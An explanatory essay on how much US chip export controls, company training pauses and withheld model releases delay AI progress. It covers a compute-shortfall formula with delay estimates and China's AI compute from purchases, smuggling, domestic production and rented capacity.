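# How much export controls, pauses and withheld releases slow AI, and who deserves credit for the delay

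## What it means to delay AI, and what has been tried

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China, partly to hold back Chinese artificial intelligence. AI companies have also slowed themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026, and developers sometimes withhold finished models from the public. People who defend or attack these decisions usually express the effect as a length of time. Any such figure compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

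Critics who blame a company for speeding up AI are making the same comparison. They mean that some capability came sooner than it would have without that company. The two questions are therefore how large the delays from export controls, pauses and withheld models have been, and whether those who delay AI deserve credit on the same terms as those who speed it up deserve blame.

### Delay and lag

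The *counterfactual delay* due to a decision is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without that decision. *Lag* is how many months one developer or country trails another at a given capability, whatever the cause. Analysts can roughly measure the lag between two countries by giving their models the same test and comparing when each country first reached a given score, but they can't observe delay because one of its two dates is hypothetical.

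Suppose China reaches some capability seven months after the United States. If China would have trailed by three months without the chip controls, the controls delayed it by four months. If it would have led by two months, they delayed it by nine. If it would have trailed by seven months anyway, they did not delay it. The observed gap is seven months in all three cases, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the controls delayed China.

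This arithmetic takes the American date as fixed. More generally:

change in lag = delay to the follower − delay to the leader

If export controls widened the American lead over China by four months, but also sped up American firms by one month, perhaps because those firms got chips that Chinese firms would have bought, then the controls delayed Chinese firms by only three months.

Lag also depends on the capability being measured, so a single number of months for "the gap" averages over different lags. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven of ten. On a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities,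 Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the best American models achieved about twenty times.

Public arguments about the controls often treat China's lag behind the United States as a measure of how much the controls have delayed it. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, whose success made people reassess their assumptions about the competition, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba as evidence that the controls have had limited effect, since both built highly capable models while the rules were in force. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) leans the other way and credits the restrictions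 with a commanding American lead in key respects. Either may be right, but we can't tell which from the two countries' relative positions. The controls could have caused a long delay even though China has a good model, if it would otherwise have had a better one, and American firms might have led by just as much in an open market.

A laboratory that cannot buy the chips it wants may adapt by renting them abroad, buying domestic ones or finding methods that need fewer. *Gross delay* is the delay before subtracting the time regained by adapting, and *net delay* is what remains afterwards. If a company stops training for six weeks, and its staff use the time to fix faults that would later have delayed them by four weeks, the gross delay is six weeks and the net delay is two. Estimates based on the number of chips withheld tend to give gross delay, while the dates on which models appear already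 reflect adaptation.

### Whose clock

The length of a delay also depends on whether we measure when a particular company reaches a capability, when a particular country does, when anyone in the world does, or when the public can use it. A decision may push back one of these dates, leave another unchanged and bring a third forward.

The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given date, so a capability reaches the frontier when the first developer achieves it. Slowing a trailing developer doesn't change that date, and slowing the leader delays it only until the runner-up catches up. If the leading company stops for six months while a rival three months behind carries on as before, the frontier is delayed by three months.

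In the example of the seven-month gap, the controls delay the world's first arrival less than they delay China. If China would have trailed by three months without the controls, they delayed China by four months and the frontier not at all. If China would have led by two months, they delayed China by nine months and the frontier by two, since the first arrival is now American and comes two months after the Chinese one would have. Crediting chip controls with slowing AI as a whole therefore requires arguing either that China would have been ahead or that American progress depends on Chinese progress, for instance through competitive pressure.

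Chip export controls could even speed up AI development at the frontier. In January 2026 the US government opened a route for some chip sales to China. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. If a sale to China can slow an American buyer, then blocking the sale can help one, and so bring frontier advances forward. The size of this effect depends on how scarce chips are. When factories are full, a chip that China does not get goes to another buyer, but when demand is weak the manufacturer may make fewer chips instead.

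The public can lose access to AI models while AI continues to advance by other measures. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. But the company still had the models, so the order did not set back the frontier of AI capability.

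### What each kind of decision takes away

Export controls are US and allied rules that require licences to sell advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing to certain buyers. They restrict access to *compute*, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that governments targeted compute because China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, while advanced chips are scarce and come through a supply chain that a few countries dominate. In the last quarter of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. *Beyond Chips* predicts that controls will slow China but not stop it, as the Western allies' export controls did with their adversaries in the Cold War.

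A *pause* is a developer's decision to stop some training or research for a time. The developer loses working time but keeps its chips, staff and knowledge. The length of the delay depends on how it uses them during the pause, and on whether the rest of its work can continue without the part it stopped.

A *withheld release* is a finished model that its developer keeps from the public, temporarily or altogether. This also denies access to other developers. Some would have used the model as a tool in their own research, and others for *distillation*, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation can let a follower pick up abilities that took the leader far more resources to produce. Withholding a model may therefore delay a rival even if it needs no extra chips and has lost no working time.

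For an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, a delay of this kind has to come before release. Anthropic could switch its models off in June 2026 because they ran on servers it controlled, but no developer or government can switch off copies that other people have already downloaded. Moonshot brought out Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its full weights for 27 July, so a single model may have two release dates, one when the public can use it and a later one when they can download it.

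### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American officials designed the controls to keep the United States ahead of its competitors, not to slow AI everywhere. Sullivan (2022), then President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Earlier policy had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan argued, the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government can widen its lead by slowing its competitors or by speeding up its own industry, and in the same speech Sullivan celebrated $52 billion of new public money for the American chip industry.

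Brookings describes how this reasoning was later applied to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks. On this view, if delaying China by a few years let American firms get there first, their advantage might be permanent. In February 2026 the article argued that AI progress had levelled off and that strict controls no longer served a purpose. The claim about progress now looks wrong, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that within months an Anthropic model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. But the article's account of the motive, which was to reach superintelligence first, doesn't depend on that claim.

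The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech. The rules, described in the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make advanced chips of its own. The bureau would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. Its stated concern was China's use of the technology for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

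A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip export rules to block workarounds. The 2022 rules had identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so a manufacturer could lower that speed and keep selling. The bureau dropped this criterion and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The bureau later stopped enforcing some other rules, and in May 2026 it had to issue guidance repeating that the licence requirement covers these subsidiaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

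In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted parties. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau's announcement, named slowing China's development of advanced AI with military potential as a primary objective, along with impairing China's domestic chip industry. In January 2025, the bureau issued a more ambitious scheme with tiers of licensing for the whole world, but the incoming Trump administration declined to enforce it.

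The government next restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules on sales to China. On 9 April 2025 it told the company that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the change, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. These sums give some idea of the compute at stake, but they do not convert directly into months of delay. Company accounts also do not reliably show where chips go. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's billings to Singapore had risen 80% to $10.1 billion, for products that the company said were almost always shipped elsewhere.

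The United States then loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. The rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped shipments of a given chip to China at half the volume sold to American users. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal". By August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the sales had ended.

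This episode shows why it is hard to estimate the delay from the rules alone. For most of 2026, American law allowed chip sales to China, but few took place. Slow American security reviews caused some of the shortfall, but Brookings notes that Beijing also set conditions and limits on imports to keep its own industry moving towards self-reliance. Washington did not cause any delay that results from China's choice to buy fewer chips, even if that choice leaves Chinese laboratories just as short of compute.

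Renting chips was the large remaining gap in the controls. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips that it could not have imported, if they were in a foreign data centre. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to this in mid-November 2026. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold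 as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 *H100-equivalents*, a unit that expresses different chips as multiples of one H100. The limit applies across linked sites as well as within a single one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above that level have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so much of the rule's effect is still to come.

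## Converting lost computing power into months of delay

Converting a loss of compute into a counterfactual delay requires knowing how fast AI improves and how much of that improvement depends on compute.

### The shortfall formula

Developers improve AI by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines the two as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. A lab with ten times as many chips, or with algorithms ten times as efficient, has ten times the effective compute.

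Compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow exponentially, so the calculation is easiest in natural logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding. Let g_C and g_A be their respective yearly growth rates in logs, so that fourfold growth in a year is a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. An unrestricted developer's log effective compute then rises by g_C + g_A each year.

Now suppose a control divides a developer's compute by k. The developer loses ln k at once. It also loses ground gradually, because researchers use compute to test which new algorithms work. If the cut slows algorithmic progress by a factor of k^α, the yearly gain from algorithms falls from g_A to g_A × k^−α. After τ years:

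shortfall in log effective compute = ln k + g_A(1 − k^−α)τ

The exponent α measures how strongly algorithmic research depends on compute. If α is 0, losing compute does not slow algorithmic progress, and if α is 1, a developer with a fifth of the compute makes a fifth of the progress. Since k stays constant, the developer's compute still grows at g_C, but from a lower base.

For example, suppose compute is cut fivefold for two years, α is 0.5, and the usual growth rates are fourfold a year for compute and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. The immediate loss is ln 5, or 1.61. Algorithms then improve at 45% of their former rate, which adds another 1.21 to the loss over the two years. The total loss is 2.82, so the developer has about one-seventeenth of the effective compute it would have had.

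We convert the lost computing power into a delay by dividing it by one of two growth rates. The delay is 13.6 months using the unrestricted rate of 2.48 a year, or 18 months using the restricted developer's own rate of 1.88 a year.

Both answers are counterfactual delays, but to different capabilities. After two years, the developer has reached a level of capability it would have reached 13.6 months earlier without the cut. If the cut continues, it will need another 18 months to reach the level it would otherwise have had after two years, because it has to make up the difference at its reduced pace.

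If the control ends after two years, neither figure applies, because the developer recovers the 1.61 as soon as it has replaced the missing chips. Only the 1.21 of lost algorithmic progress remains, which is a delay of about six months at the unrestricted rate.

### Current growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of threefold to sixtyfold. The top of that range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match a given capability score. Epoch AI's best guess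 is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

The table applies the formula to a fivefold cut after two years, first with the growth rates from the illustration and then with Epoch AI's current figures. "Level reached" is the developer's capability after two years, and "level missed" is what it would have been without the cut.

| Yearly growth | α | Shortfall | Delay to level reached | Delay to level missed |
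|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 0.3 | 2.45 | 11.8 months | 14.2 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 0.5 | 2.82 | 13.6 months | 18.0 months |
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 0.7 | 3.09 | 14.9 months | 21.3 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 10× | 0.3 | 3.37 | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 10× | 0.5 | 4.16 | 12.7 months | 18.9 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 10× | 0.7 | 4.72 | 14.5 months | 24.1 months |

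The disagreement about algorithmic progress matters little for the delay to the level reached. With α at 0.5, that delay rises only from 12.4 to 12.9 months across Epoch AI's whole interval, from twofold to fiftyfold progress a year. Faster algorithmic progress means a larger shortfall, but each unit of shortfall then corresponds to less time. The delay to the level missed varies more, from 14.9 to 21.2 months.

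How long the cut lasts matters far more. At current rates and an α of 0.5, the level AI has reached is 8.8 months late after one year of the cut and 20.6 months late after four.

The delays also depend on how fast compute is assumed to grow, since lost compute takes longer to replace when growth is slow. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year worldwide. Frontier training compute grows twice as fast because developers have also been training for longer and on more chips at once. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If growth in training compute slowed to the 2.5-fold rate of chip sales, the two delays would rise from 12.7 to 15.5 months and from 18.9 to 25.6 months.

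### How much algorithmic research depends on compute

Nobody has measured α well. One participant in an online forum debate judged that a fivefold cut in computing power would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers, which implies an α of 0.43. Once AI systems do the research, the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, an α of 0.78, because a developer with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments, though each researcher would be as fast and skilled as before. At current growth rates, the level reached would be 12 months behind with human researchers and 15 months behind with automated ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, without estimating it, that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, an α of 0.5.

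Company budgets offer some evidence about α. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly between chips and researchers, the share it spends on chips indicates how much extra research it would get from slightly more compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at 59% to 75% and settle on 0.67. The true α could be lower, because doubling all research inputs may produce less than twice the progress. The estimate also applies to small changes in compute and may not hold for a fivefold cut.

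The effect of a large cut depends on whether people can replace chips. Researchers who are short of compute can think harder about which experiments to run, but at some point they may have to test an idea at scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as wages and chip prices moved between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is high when one input can easily replace the other, and zero when adding one doesn't help without more of the other.

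The study's baseline model gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that chips and people are good substitutes. A second model, in which experiments must grow with the largest models, gave about zero. If the baseline model is right, α shrinks as the cut deepens, because staff take over more of the work. If the second is right, α rises towards 1, or somewhat less if research has diminishing returns. Neither estimate deserves much weight. The study has only 27 observations, and for lack of data it sets research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year, whereas Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments.

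Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues say that the split of research spending between staff, data and compute is one of the biggest unknowns, and they ask companies to publish it.

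### Whether the delay keeps growing

Under the formula, a constant fivefold cut slows algorithmic progress by the same factor for ever, so the delay grows without limit. Economists usually assume instead that ideas become harder to find as a field advances. A developer that has fallen behind still has easier ideas left to find, so its progress gradually recovers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this model to AI, with compute for experiments as the only research input. Its equations imply that a developer with a fifth of the compute eventually follows the same path as before, delayed by the time compute takes to grow fivefold, which is one year at the current rate. The value of α affects how quickly the delay builds up, but not its final length. On this model, the 12.7-month delay in the table is slightly too high, and the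 20.6-month delay after four years is much too high.

If a control instead slows the growth of compute, the gap widens every year. Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 50% reliability. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When the model includes human researchers, the reduction is still about 45%.

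Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Slower compute growth therefore delays AI only slightly at first, but much more later. In a test of the model, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, on logarithmic scales, within two families of open-weight models. This relationship held over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays would be even longer.

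Other evidence ties algorithmic progress to compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in logs, to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute.

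If so, a developer with fewer chips immediately gets less out of the same published algorithm, whatever happens to its research. But Epoch AI points out that the largest of these experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the results are extrapolated.

Critics of this argument note that researchers first found the transformer with about as much compute as one H100 chip supplies in an hour. A laboratory with few chips might therefore still find the next big idea, though confirming that it works may take more compute. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small models and fail in large ones.

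None of these models includes the help that researchers get from AI. A developer with less compute has weaker AI systems and so gets less help building the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current figure at about 9% and think it has been rising. A given cut in compute causes a longer delay as this feedback gets stronger.

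### How long controls take to bite

A ban on chip sales starts to affect new models after one to two years, because companies need perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 to develop a model with them. It can affect the use of existing models sooner, since running them requires no training.

Even a total ban on sales leaves a developer with the chips it already owns. If its stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with world sales, after one year without deliveries it has 40% of the compute it would have had, and after two years 16%. A fivefold shortfall takes about 21 months to build up. If the cut in compute deepens steadily and reaches fivefold at the end of the second year, the delay to the level reached is 9.4 months at current rates, compared with 12.7 months for an immediate cut.

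Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have an effect, because a factory that cannot buy new machines keeps using the ones it has and falls behind when it tries to expand or make more advanced chips. China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, since 2019. The effect on SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was apparent by about 2023. With a similar lag, tool controls from 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably take longer to have an effect than controls on chips, but less time than controls on tools.

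Tool controls affect cost as well as quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that they make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale frontier training requires. Chinese developers can still train on domestic chips when they can't get Western ones, but they pay more.

These intervals limit which rules could have affected which models. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 had time to affect the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, but the December 2024 controls on chipmaking tools had probably done little by then. Limits on renting chips can work fastest, because a customer who loses access to a data centre loses chips it is already using.

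### Idle chips and copied methods

The formula also assumes that the developer was already using all its compute. A developer with stored or underused chips can put them to work when deliveries stop. In that case, k should be the reduction in compute in use, which may be much smaller than the reduction in deliveries.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses research while its compute keeps growing. In the model, the pause delays the next milestone by its full length, but delays later ones by less because the laboratory resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped and so moves faster. Estimating the lasting delay from the chip-hours left unused during a pause would therefore overstate it.

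Copying shrinks the formula's other term, which accounts for slower progress in algorithms. A restricted developer can read papers, hire people from the leading developers and reconstruct their methods. If it could copy every algorithmic advance immediately, that term would vanish and only ln k would remain. At current growth rates, a fivefold cut in computing power would delay the level it reaches by 4.9 months, compared with 12.7 months for a developer that copies nothing.

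The true delay probably lies between these figures. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. If the restricted developer would otherwise have matched the leader, and it closes its algorithmic gap at that rate, the delay after two years is 7.8 months. Gan chose the copying rate to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the rate is not a measurement.

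Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't close the whole gap by copying. Knowledge flows from poorer laboratories to richer ones as well, and a follower that learns a new method still has to spend perhaps three months on a training run while the leader keeps advancing.

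Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That average falls between the formula's estimates of 4.9 months with perfect copying and 12.7 months with no copying. This doesn't confirm the formula, because a lag behind American models is different from a delay caused by lost computing power, and the fivefold cut in computing power was only an assumption.

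## How much computing power the controls kept from China

In the shortfall formula, k is the compute a developer would have had without a control, divided by the compute it actually has. Analysts can estimate China's actual compute by adding up foreign chips bought legally, chips from Chinese companies, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is harder to estimate what China would have had in an open market, and plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

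### China's compute at the end of 2025

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up China's chips by source and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
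| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

This total has to cover everything from chatbots to surveillance. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at somewhat under 4 million at the same date.

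The rules changed which chips China could legally buy. In the year after October 2022, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. After the 2023 revision they bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power, so together they add just 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting chips without adjusting for their power is therefore misleading. For example, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of only three to one.

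H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic speed, understate the H20's value for running models, because that task often depends more on memory speed. The H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than the H100 for serving users. The controls therefore reduced China's capacity to train models more than its capacity to run them.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, checks the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. Corvino estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. If installed chips are busy 55% of the time, as he assumed, this requires 431,000, and training adds 128,000. He also assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at a given moment, which raises his estimate from 558,000 to 2.8 million.

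The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the 20% figure. Using 10% would have given 5.6 million, and using 30% would have given 1.9 million. The method also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests or training runs. Dividing only the roughly 271,000 chips at work by 20% gives 1.4 million.

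A reader of the supply-side article cited an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is 0.8 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, depending on the numerical precision behind the figure. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute, not counting what it rents abroad. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

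Epoch AI estimated this range in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted in 2024 and 2025. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and reporting on chips missing from a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI discounted them for errors and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, though anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. This produced a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

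Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI estimated it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

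Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the estimate based on legal and press cases. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme result from one calculation is usually paired with a moderate one from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two calculations' errors are independent, which they may not be because the calculations share some sources.

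ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is lower than Epoch AI's because Epoch AI counts about a quarter more chips and assumes that more of them were powerful recent models such as Nvidia's Blackwell B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. These two differences contribute about equally. Customs records also give some support for large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per unit in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference equals about 180,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may already be in the tally.

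These disagreements have a modest effect on China's total. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median raises the total from 2.8 million to about 3 million. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval give totals of 2.7 million and 4 million.

### Compute rented abroad

Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

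The upper end of that range, 9 million H100-equivalents, is roughly all the compute for hire in the world, so Chinese customers could have reached it only by renting everything. King calculated it by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracting the chips sold to China, those belonging to companies that don't rent them out, and those serving American frontier laboratories. The lower end comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000. ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million is similar, but it includes a guessed multiplier for undiscovered deals.

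According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. These provide about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, nearly twice that of all the H200s ByteDance and Tencent together had received by August 2026. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

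Chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad should count towards their computing power for training as well as for serving users. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of communication delays, but a training run mostly needs fast links between chips within a data centre.

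### What China can make

Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chip companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the estimate's range.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind. The rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies smuggled in or stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

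If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it, it would produce only 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028.

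Part of China's "domestic" compute also came from abroad. Huawei obtained nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. These chips reflect a leak in the controls more than the strength of Chinese factories. Their specifications may also overstate their performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, whereas ChinaTalk's conversion puts it at 77%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

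### What China would have bought

One way to estimate China's purchases in an open market is to extend its earlier share of Nvidia's sales. McGuire puts that share at 20% to 25% of revenue before the controls. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, uses 26%, which it converts to about 16% of the revenue of all American AI chipmakers because Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them. Sixteen per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 3.2 million, and adding China's own chips gives 4.1 million.

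The weakness of this baseline is that the old share comes from a different market. Before 2022, gaming cards made up much of Nvidia's business, and the boom in language models had not begun. The Institute for Progress therefore also considers a case in which China buys 45% of Nvidia's output. The precedent is chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue from Chinese customers. But those customers were stockpiling partly because they feared further controls, and they would have had less reason to stockpile if there had never been any controls.

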